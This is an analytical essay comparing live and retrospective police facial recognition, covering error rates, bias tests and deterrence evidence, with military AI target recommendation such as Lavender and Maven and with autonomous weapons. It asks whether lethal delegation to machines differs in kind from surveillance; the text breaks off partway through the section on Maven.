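# Facial recognition in policing and automated targeting in war: why letting machines make lethal decisions is treated as a different kind of risk

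## The two uses of AI, and what a difference in kind would mean

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with others made from stored faces. Police forces use it to look for wanted people in recorded images or live footage of crowds, and they hope the cameras will also deter some crime. Armed forces use AI to analyse drone footage, intercepted calls and other intelligence, and to propose people or buildings to attack. They also have weapons that, once a soldier switches them on, select and strike targets with no further human action. The term "automated targeting" covers both military uses.

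Many people tolerate police use of facial recognition, given safeguards, but reject the most automated military targeting outright. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" on autonomous targeting, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Campaigners against police surveillance sometimes want outright bans too, so strong language alone does not show that the two uses differ in kind. They would differ in kind if some objection applied to lethal machines but did not apply, even weakly, to a camera on a shopping street.

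### What each system does

Police who run live facial recognition begin with a watchlist, a set of stored faces of the people they want to find. The software picks out each face in the camera's view, converts it to numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the list. When a score passes a preset threshold, the software sends an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Retrospective facial recognition makes the same comparison with a recorded image, such as a still from a shop's camera, and usually returns several candidates ranked by score. Both methods measure how similar two images are, so an officer still has to establish who the person is.

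A target recommendation system proposes people or objects to attack and leaves approval to a person. It is one kind of AI decision-support system. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes these systems as tools that combine sources such as satellite imagery, social media feeds and mobile phone signals and present analyses, recommendations and predictions to a decision maker. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that only process intelligence from those that also nominate targets. Israel's Lavender nominates targets by scoring people on phone records, social media connections and changes of address. Wood and colleagues consider such systems much more fraught because they let people offload the choice of who might die.

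The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of, say, one type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular vehicle or person the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as a crude example.

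The United States uses a very similar definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the missile to the target. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The ICRC similarly does not class a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already defined. The two definitions differ on mines, which the directive does not cover.

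Neither definition covers software that only recommends targets. The ICRC does not count decision support as an autonomous weapon, and the directive applies only to weapon systems, which seems to exclude a program that produces a list of targets. Much of the argument about "killer robots" therefore leaves out software that may already shape more decisions to kill than autonomous weapons do.

### Three cases on two axes

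Three cases illustrate the comparison. In case A, a street camera flags a passer-by as a likely match for someone on a watchlist, and an officer checks the match before acting. In case B, software puts a man on a list of proposed targets, and an officer approves the strike. In case C, a drone out of radio contact picks its own target inside a set area and attacks it. Case C closely resembles Ukrainian intelligence's description of Russia's V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

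The cases differ first in how directly the output leads to lethal force. In case A, it leads to a second look and perhaps a conversation or an arrest. Police in many countries carry guns and a stop can go badly wrong, but someone has to make a further choice before anyone shoots. In case B, the whole purpose of the output is a strike, though the strike must be approved first. In case C, the output leads directly to a strike, with no approval step.

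A system's place on this axis depends more on its use than on its code. Clearview AI, which built a face-matching system from images scraped from the internet, has offered its services to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues think the likely uses include identifying the dead, screening people at checkpoints and spotting possible enemy combatants. If an army used those matches to add people to a strike list, the technology of case A would be used for case B. Wood and colleagues point out that software for intelligence analysis and software for nominating targets can make the same mistakes at the same rate and differ only in the significance of their output.

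The cases also differ in how much of the decision people have delegated to a machine. An attack involves finding possible targets, identifying them, choosing among them, approving the strike and firing, and an armed force can automate any of these steps and leave the others to people. Writers often sort such systems into those with a human "in the loop" (nothing happens until a person acts), "on the loop" (a person supervises and can step in) and "out of the loop". *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopaedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, treats the difference between the last two as generally one of degree. A commander can turn off a sentry gun but cannot watch and react as fast as it can fire.

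Even the Pentagon's distinction between selecting a target and merely attacking it can be unclear in practice. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive does not settle whether an operator has selected those targets.

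The formal division of decisions between human and machine also does not always match the real one. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and of officers who become a "human rubber stamp". An officer in case B who approves every name has delegated nearly as much as the one who launches the drone in case C. Conversely, the defence company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

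Official wording adds to the confusion. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this does not require a human in the loop, because a person can exercise that judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service's reading, since it sets out an approval process for weapons that need no operator after activation. President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026. Many critics of autonomous weapons want a stricter standard called meaningful human control, which requires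 that a person understand a use of force, be able to stop it and answer for it. Case C fails that standard, however carefully the officer thought before launch, because the radio link is gone and nobody can call the drone back.

Comparing A with C alone would show very little, because they differ in both lethality and human control. B has the same deadly outcome as C but keeps the human check found in A. An objection that applies equally to B and C must therefore be about killing based on a machine's output, while one that applies only to C is about removing the person. The fourth combination is full delegation without lethal force, such as an unstaffed turnstile that refuses entry to anyone whose face does not match. People may find the turnstile irritating or unfair, but few would call it a moral red line, which suggests that delegation troubles them mainly when it is combined with killing.

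### Errors, base rates and the rules of attack

A false positive is a report of a match or a target where there is none. A false negative is a failure to detect a real one, such as a wanted man or an enemy vehicle. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so the right setting depends on how much harm each error does. In case A, a false positive usually delays and embarrasses an innocent person, and occasionally does much more harm. In cases B and C, it may kill someone. False negatives can also kill, as when an air-defence system lets a missile through, so a military that set every threshold to minimise false positives would lose more of its own people.

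How much to trust an alert also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. In an invented example, 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. That produces about 100 false alerts and nine true ones, so an alert is right about one time in twelve. If a weapon with the same error rates searched a stretch of desert holding 100 enemy vehicles and 100 civilian ones, it would find about 90 of the enemy vehicles and have roughly a one in ten chance of picking out at least one civilian vehicle.

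The software is equally accurate in both places, but a larger share of its matches are wrong where targets are rare. This helps explain why armed forces have so far been able to accept autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that they mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. A weapon that had to find a few fighters among the residents of a city would have the same problem as the street camera, and its false matches could kill civilians.

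An attack can also be unlawful when the system has recognised its target correctly. Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including every feasible step to verify the target and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

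In the ICRC's view, people must make these judgments whatever technical tasks they give to machines. In case B the officer can at least apply the rules to one man at a known place and time. In case C the officer who launches the drone must apply them in advance to every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC writes that this creates difficulties that "do not exist, or do not exist to the same degree" with weapons whose user picks the target. It matters a great deal whether the difficulties are unique to weapons like the drone or only greater with them.

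### Degree, kind and "categorically different risk"

Two things differ in degree when one has more of something they share, so that a large enough change in the amount would close the gap. They differ in kind when one has a feature the other lacks and no change in amount would supply it. Suppose a man takes a neighbour's car without asking and drives it badly. Driving lessons would answer the neighbour's complaint about the driving, but taking the car would be just as wrong if the man drove well.

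Objections to automated targeting divide in the same way. Contingent objections would weaken or vanish if the machine performed better, while principled ones would stand even if it made no mistakes. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* contains both. It raises the problem of how a user can be sure that the shape that triggers a strike will be a military vehicle and not a civilian car, which a good enough sensor could in theory solve. It also objects to "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software" as a dehumanising process, an objection that would remain however good the sensor was. The ICRC bases its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people on both the risk of breaking the law and ethical unacceptability. Using both makes sense as policy, since a government unmoved by one might be persuaded by the other, but for anyone asking whether lethal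 delegation differs in kind, it obscures which ground the call mainly depends on.

A contingent objection can still be strong, and even permanent. The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce the signs of surrender, or a civilian's reasons for carrying a weapon, to a formula in a target profile. If so, better engineering may never remove the objection, but it would still be an objection about performance. Contingent objections can also support absolute rules, so a total ban on something does not show that it is wrong in principle. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 because of the harm that mines had done to civilians, and the ban makes no exception for carefully laid minefields.

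Relying on contingent objections alone is risky, because they can become arguments for the weapons if the facts change. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who predicted in 2005 that robots would do a better job than human soldiers, since they do not get hungry or afraid or forget their orders. If he turns out to be right about civilian deaths, everyone who opposed the weapons only because of their errors will have a reason to support them.

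The phrase "categorically different risk" is awkward because risk ordinarily combines how likely a harm is with how bad it is, and both vary by degree. The simplest version multiplies the two. If a wrongful death counts as 10,000 times worse than a wrongful police stop, a weapon that errs 10,000 times less often than a police camera carries the same risk. Many people will reject this calculation because they think no number of unjustified stops adds up to a death, and they may well be right. But their objection distinguishes police facial recognition from all killing in war, including killing by soldiers who chose the target themselves. It doesn't distinguish those soldiers from a drone that chooses its own targets, because the harm is a death in either case and the only thing left to compare is how often each kills the wrong person.

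A categorical objection does not depend on risk. If killing a person wrongs him when no human has judged that he should die, then the operators of the drone in case C commit that wrong every time it works as they intended. Someone who calls lethal delegation a categorically different risk may mean that the danger is very large, that death is unlike other harms, or that the act would be wrong even if everything went as intended. Only the last claim would distinguish the autonomous weapon from the soldier as well as from the camera. It is also the hardest to support with evidence, because records of accidents or safe operation could neither confirm nor refute it.

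## Facial recognition in policing: how it errs and who can correct it

When police scan a crowd with facial recognition, the software can alert an officer to a match within moments, while a conviction may take months to follow. The software makes its mistakes before the alert, where nobody can see them happen, and most of the chances to correct them come after it.

### From the watchlist to the courtroom

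Police staff compile a watchlist before anyone switches on a camera. London's main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), mostly used lists of 17,000 to 19,000 faces between January and mid-October 2026, according to its log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Senior officers from the Met and South Wales Police told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that they choose images by category of crime and do not assess the threat each person poses, Computer Weekly reported. A list compiled that way could include someone the police no longer have good reason to look for. The software might then match him correctly, and only an officer who checked the record behind the picture would notice the problem.

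The software has to find the faces in each camera frame. It can miss people who look away, stand in shadow or wear a scarf. If it misses someone on the watchlist, the police lose a chance to arrest that person and never learn of the error.

The software then converts each face into numbers. Ideally, these change little when the same person appears in different light or at a different angle, and differ clearly between any two people. Blur and ageing make the numbers less reliable in both respects. An officer could not detect this by reading the numbers, because they do not correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose.

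Next, the software scores each face against the watchlist. A longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it. The Met logged a threshold of 0.64 at every deployment. The score measures resemblance, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person.

A score above the threshold triggers an alert. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, an officer on the ground then decides what action to take, if any. An officer who sees that the pictures show two different people can drop the matter, and the passer-by may never know about it. If the officer stops him, the passer-by can give his name and show identification. To arrest him, the officer needs reasonable grounds to think he has committed an offence, so a similarity score alone should not be enough. After an arrest, custody staff can compare fingerprints, prosecutors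 can drop the case and a court can acquit, but the mistake does him more harm the later it is corrected.

All this depends on officers being willing to believe that the software is wrong. In February 2024 the Met's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson as a suspect. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents, South East Londoner reported. The documents should have ended the stop almost at once, and automation bias may be why they did not.

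### Ten false alerts in three million faces

Thompson's experience seems to be unusual. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Met's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The deployments led to 962 arrests. None followed a false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten people the system wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

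The same ten false alerts give two very different error rates, depending on whether they are divided by the number of faces or the number of alerts. Ten among 3,147,436 faces is about 3.2 per million, or the 0.0003% that the Met publicises. This is roughly an innocent person's risk of being wrongly flagged when walking past the camera. Ten among 2,077 alerts is 0.48%, or about one in 208. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs this second rate. It is about 1,500 times higher because the system produced only one alert for every 1,500 or so faces.

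Even the higher rate is far better than the rate in the earlier invented example, where only one alert in twelve was right. The Met's system wrongly flagged innocent people about 300 times less often than the invented one, and people on the watchlist made up a larger share of the crowd.

South East Londoner reports that, according to deployment records, the share of live facial recognition alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Someone who opposed the technology in 2020 only because most of its alerts were wrong would now have little reason to oppose it.

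The Met's 2026 log has no totals and a few typing errors, so the 2026 figures below are approximate sums of its rows.

| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | about 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | about 2,880 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 0.48% | 0.59% |
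| Arrests | 962 | about 1,500 |

Both error rates are slightly higher in 2026, but there were so few false alerts that the difference could easily be chance. The system performed about as well as before, but more people were wrongly flagged because the force scanned about 50% more faces, in a shorter period.

The log also lists about 50 of the 2026 alerts as true but "unconfirmed", which seems to mean that officers thought the match was right but did not establish who the person was. If all of those matches were wrong, the share of false alerts would be about 2.3%, which is still low but four times the rate in the table.

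### What the figures leave out

None of these figures includes false negatives, the people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert. Police can't count them in an ordinary deployment because they only learn about the people the system catches. Testers can estimate the number by adding volunteers to a watchlist and sending them past the cameras. A force could reach a false alert rate of almost zero by setting the threshold so high that the system hardly ever found anyone, so the rate alone is a poor measure of how well the system works.

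Ten false alerts are also too few for a good test of racial bias. Eight of the ten people were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, a fair system would produce eight or more black people among ten false alerts about 5% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of bias. If the crowds resembled London as a whole, where about one resident in seven is black, this would happen less than once in 100,000 times.

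The real crowds may well have differed from London's population, since the Met mostly sends its cameras to crime hotspots. A system can also make more false matches among black passers-by if the watchlist contains more black faces for them to resemble. So the ten cases do not prove that the algorithm is biased, but most of its errors that year still affected black Londoners.

Controlled tests with many more faces are a better way to look for bias. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, found the Met's system accurate and balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Other tests have found large differences between groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software,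 cites a Federation of American Scientists article on the best-performing system as of March 2025, whose false positive rate was 358 times as high among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Both rates could still be low, but with a ratio that large, an average can hide nearly all of the risk to one group.

### Searching old images for a suspect

The Met's good record with live cameras does not carry over to retrospective searches. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition*, investigators send a picture of an unknown person to a trained operator, who compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database holds more than 16 million images, including many of people who were never charged.

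The length of the candidate list depends on the maximum number of matches to return and the threshold a stored picture must pass to be included (NPL, 2025). If the police have never photographed the culprit, the search can still return several innocent people who look like him. A bigger database makes this worse, because it is likely to contain closer lookalikes.

A list of candidates is therefore different from an identification. UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp, which attributes the figures to the police inspectorate. In Scotland, the Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or about 2%. The two percentages come from different forces and measure different things, so the gap between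 them is not an error rate. But many searches probably return faces without helping to solve a crime.

An American case shows what can happen when police treat a possible match as the culprit. A Tennessee woman spent about six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota after a facial recognition search linked her to pictures of the suspect. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case, but investigators could have looked for such evidence before anyone arrested her.

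Police in the Jacksonville area of Florida have also made wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches. In one case, police had footage of a man suspected of trying to lure a child, and the software matched it to a resident of Fort Myers, hundreds of miles away. Witnesses then picked the Fort Myers man out of a set of photographs, but this did not independently confirm the match. The software had chosen him because he resembled the man in the footage, so a witness who remembered the suspect's face was likely to choose him too. Good corroboration has to come from evidence other than appearance, such as phone records or a receipt.

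In November 2026 the UK's police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported similar weaknesses in retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others knew but made too few further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Operators also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

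HMICFRS also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Home Office ministers had known about this bias since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, found out more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner.

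The UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* said that police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the bias. It also announced the inspection that HMICFRS later carried out. The inspectors' findings undermine that assurance, because if some investigators do not know that a match needs checking, they may pass on the algorithm's errors instead of catching them. The findings do not show how often this led to a wrongful arrest, and a small number of bad cases among hundreds of thousands of searches would be consistent with most officers checking properly.

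### Why the two uses fail differently

Live and retrospective searches use much the same technology, but a mistaken match is far easier to correct when a live search leads an officer to stop someone on the street. The officer can compare the person's face with the picture and ask who they are, and the person can object straight away. A woman wrongly matched in a retrospective search in another state knows nothing about it until the police arrive with a warrant, and by then an investigator may have built a case against her.

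Live and retrospective matches also raise different questions for the police. A live alert suggests that a passer-by is someone the police are already looking for, and his documents or fingerprints can usually confirm or refute that. A retrospective match suggests that a named person is the stranger in the footage. Proof of her identity does not help her, because nobody disputes it, so she has to show, perhaps months later, that she was somewhere else at the time.

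Police also find out about most false alerts on the street within minutes, and can count them. A false candidate in a retrospective search may never come to light if the investigator ignores it, or if the suspect pleads guilty to a crime she did not commit. Some forces do not log every search, so a person could become a suspect and no one could find out why. Retrospective searches therefore have no equivalent of the Met's figure of one false alert in 208, which makes it hard to say how much more dangerous they are.

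HMICFRS also complained that no comprehensive law governs the technology, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need. A week before the inspectors reported, the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A watchdog with full access to search logs could find errors that neither the suspect nor the investigator would notice, but it could do little about the searches that nobody recorded.

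### Catching wanted people and deterring crime

Supporters of facial recognition credit it with two benefits that need different evidence. There is strong evidence for the first, that it finds wanted people. Of the people arrested after the Met's deployments in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met itself, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, the cameras identified a man whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. Police would probably have caught some of these people anyway, but the man at the Carnival might well have continued to avoid arrest.

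Fewer than half of the Met's alerts ended in an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Their alerts were not necessarily mistaken, because the watchlist also includes people who have to obey court orders. Police therefore often use the cameras to check on people they have no grounds to arrest when they stop them. In Lewisham, for example, an alert led officers to a registered sex offender whose order banned him from hiding his browsing history. They found that he had a private browsing app, and he went to prison for 20 months.

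Arrest numbers also depend heavily on where the cameras are. Police in the London borough of Croydon made 173 arrests in a six-month pilot during which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). A five-month trial in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces and led to 122 arrests (Bot Mutiny). London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026).

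The second supposed benefit is deterrence, where people avoid committing crimes because they expect the cameras to identify them. Arrest counts cannot measure deterrence because they leave out the people who were deterred. Researchers instead have to estimate how much crime there would have been without the technology.

In the best-known attempt, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied 268 US cities using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime in places that adopted a technology with the change in places that did not. To take invented figures, if the murder rate fell from 12 to 9 per 100,000 people in cities that adopted facial recognition and from 10 to 9 in the others, the method would attribute the extra fall of two per 100,000 to the technology. Comparing changes instead of levels allows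 for the fact that some cities were more violent to begin with.

Johnson and colleagues found that facial recognition contributed to lower rates of serious violence and murder. Their method assumes that, without facial recognition, crime would have changed by the same amount in the cities that adopted it and the comparison cities. This may be false if the cities that bought the software also hired more detectives or bought licence-plate readers at about the same time. With 268 cities in the study, one unusual city is unlikely to explain the result, but a larger sample does not remove bias from these other changes.

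The study also does not separate deterrence from the effect of imprisoning offenders. If detectives use the software to identify a violent man and he goes to prison, violence may fall because he is locked up, even if the software deters no one else. American police mainly use facial recognition to search recorded images, so the result is weak evidence of whether a camera on a shopping street deters crime there.

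In the Croydon pilot, the Met attached cameras to street fixtures such as lampposts and monitored them remotely. Recorded crime fell by 10.5%, but the pilot didn't include a similar area without cameras for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. If crime had fallen by 8% in comparable town centres, for example, the cameras could account for only about 2.5 percentage points. Officers were also on the street to respond to alerts, and their presence alone may have deterred people. Some offenders may have moved to streets without cameras.

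The Met had not released its full evaluation of the pilot by June 2026, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The Met's deployment log allows a rough check of a narrower kind of deterrence, whether the cameras kept wanted people away from North End, Croydon's main shopping street. If they did, alerts should have become rarer. The log lists 30 deployments there between January and October 2026. The first 15 averaged 13.5 alerts each and the last 15 averaged 14.5. These figures do not suggest that wanted people were learning to stay away, but they are weak evidence because crowds and watchlists differed. Wanted people may also be harder to deter than shoplifters.

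The case for live facial recognition currently rests mainly on arrests. The cameras may well deter crime too, but a convincing test would require several similar areas, with cameras used in a randomly chosen subset.

### Harms that need no error

A perfectly accurate system would remove the danger of arresting the wrong person but increase some other dangers, most obviously tracking. If cameras across a city recognised everyone and kept the results, the police could look up where anyone had been and whom they had met. British police forces do not currently do this. The government's factsheet says that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match the watchlist, and that police destroy the watchlist after each operation.

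Those are rules about how to use the system, and a later government could change them without building much new technology. HMICFRS found that police forces had broken their own rules by keeping custody photographs they should have deleted. Fixed cameras make tracking easier than occasional visits by a police van, and the Met planned to install them in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

Accurate identification can also discourage people from protesting. A protester who fears for her job or immigration status may stay at home because she expects the camera to recognise her correctly. The number of people who do this is hard to measure because they don't appear in police records. South Wales Police used live facial recognition on activists at an arms fair in Cardiff, and a legal challenge followed. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used the technology unlawfully,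 Computer Weekly reported, because it had not properly assessed the effects on data protection or considered possible discrimination. The court also found that the force had violated the claimant's privacy, but it did not rule out all police use of the technology.

A more general loss is anonymity in public. Big Brother Watch says the cameras risk making London "feel like an open prison". Defenders can point out that nobody has ever had a right to go unseen on a busy street, and that constables have always been free to compare passers-by with photographs of wanted men. But a constable can remember perhaps a few dozen faces, while the Met's system compares every passer-by with about 18,000. This difference in degree is large enough to allow a kind of surveillance that no force could afford to carry out with constables.

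The Met points out that it puts up signs wherever it uses the cameras, and a court has found that its policy complies with human rights law and contains effective safeguards. These are good reasons to think London's current use of the cameras is much less harmful than what critics fear. They do less to address concerns about what a less careful force or government would do with the same cameras.

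Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, thinks no safeguards would be enough. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025), he argues that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is fully accurate. This is a principled objection by the definition used earlier, since it would still apply if there were no false matches. Critics of lethal machines therefore need more than an objection that does not depend on errors to distinguish those machines from police facial recognition, whose critics have one too.

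The objection to accurate surveillance is that it gives the police power over everyone else, and it would apply equally if thousands of human officers did the watching. More human checks would not answer this objection. An officer who reviews every alert can prevent a wrongful arrest, but by then the system has already scanned everyone on the street.

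## AI that recommends targets, and the person who approves them

After a mistaken police alert, people have several chances to discover the mistake, most of them after an officer has acted on it, when the suspect can still be released or the charges dropped. In case B, an officer approves a strike on a man proposed by software, and that approval is usually the last chance to catch a mistake. The software only makes an assessment, like the police camera, so anyone who wants to draw a sharp line between watching and killing has to explain what the officer's approval adds.

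### From surveillance data to a strike

Software first combines an armed force's surveillance data. It then marks objects such as trucks, or scores people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of known fighters. Analysts try to identify the object or person and record the coordinates. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it would kill, lawyers review the plan, a commander approves it and a crew fires.

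US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, for which nobody has had years to gather evidence. The slower process for fixed targets gives people more chances to catch a mistake, but the information also has more time to go out of date.

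Before a proposal reaches the person who approves it, other people have decided which phones to monitor, what behaviour counts as suspicious and how high a score has to be for someone to be proposed as a target. The approver may see little more than a name, a score and a location. He can reject a proposal that looks wrong, but he cannot easily tell how many doubtful judgments went into the others.

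### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has reportedly used at least two target recommendation systems in Gaza. Lavender scores people, while the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identifies buildings that militants may be using. The Conversation cites a report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they go home, often to their families.

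Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to two sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Democracy Now! reported that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone, according to Longreads (2024). One source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the software's choices were wrong.

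If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. About 0.5% of the Met's live alerts are false, but the two rates are not strictly comparable, because a police officer can ask a passer-by who he is, while an army usually has to compare a name with other intelligence that may also be wrong. The number of errors also depends on how close a person's ties to Hamas must be for him to count as a fighter, which people have to decide before software can apply it.

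At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Fifteen officers could have spent five minutes on each name in the same time. The Israeli army is large enough to have found fifteen officers, so if the account is accurate, the short reviews probably reflected a choice about how much checking the names deserved.

More time would not have helped much if the officers had spent it on the same check, confirming that the target was male. That check catches a mistake only when the software has marked a woman, so it would miss a man who was marked because he had bought a fighter's old phone.

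People also decided how many bystanders the army could kill. According to Nordot, sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander. Better software could have reduced Lavender's 10% error rate, but even a version that never marked the wrong man would have led to the bombing of homes with families inside unless someone changed those limits.

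The army disputes much of this. It says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. Nover noted in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

In both accounts, a person approves each strike, so Lavender belongs to case B even on the critics' version. The accounts differ on how much checking this involved. The army has not published records that would settle the matter, such as how often officers rejected a name, and outsiders cannot question the anonymous sources. Still, several insiders described the same practice, and an officer's recollection of deciding in 20 seconds is compatible with a general statement that humans decide.

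In a 2021 book written under a pen name, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, proposed a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets during a war. It would remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024). The officers who slow the process down are also supposed to catch its mistakes, although slow approval can make an army miss opportunities.

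### A face match at a checkpoint

Israel has also used facial recognition in Gaza. In March 2024 Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times that military intelligence was running a programme that combined software from Corsight, an Israeli company, with Google Photos. The army first used it to look for Israeli hostages and later for people with ties to Hamas. Soldiers set up cameras at checkpoints on a road that Palestinians were using to flee south.

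In November 2023 the system flagged the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha as he walked through one of these checkpoints with his family. Soldiers detained him for two days and interrogated him, and he says they beat him. Israeli officers told Frenkel that the software had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, partly because it performed poorly on grainy footage and obscured faces.

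Abu Toha's treatment was far worse than a mistaken stop in London, but he was still alive when the army decided to release him. If the army had used the same match to put him on a list of people to bomb, it would not have interrogated him before the strike. Frenkel described detentions and did not show that a face match alone led to an air strike. She did show that the army scanned pedestrians much as a police force does, with the same kind of software, during a war in which it was also choosing people to kill.

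### Maven before the war with Iran

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to surveillance data. Google helped at first but withdrew after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, Democracy Now! reported. The data company Palantir then took over. Its Maven Smart System shows drone, satellite, radar and other data on one screen. It can suggest targets, rank them and match them with weapons. An officer can then plan a strike by clicking and dragging.

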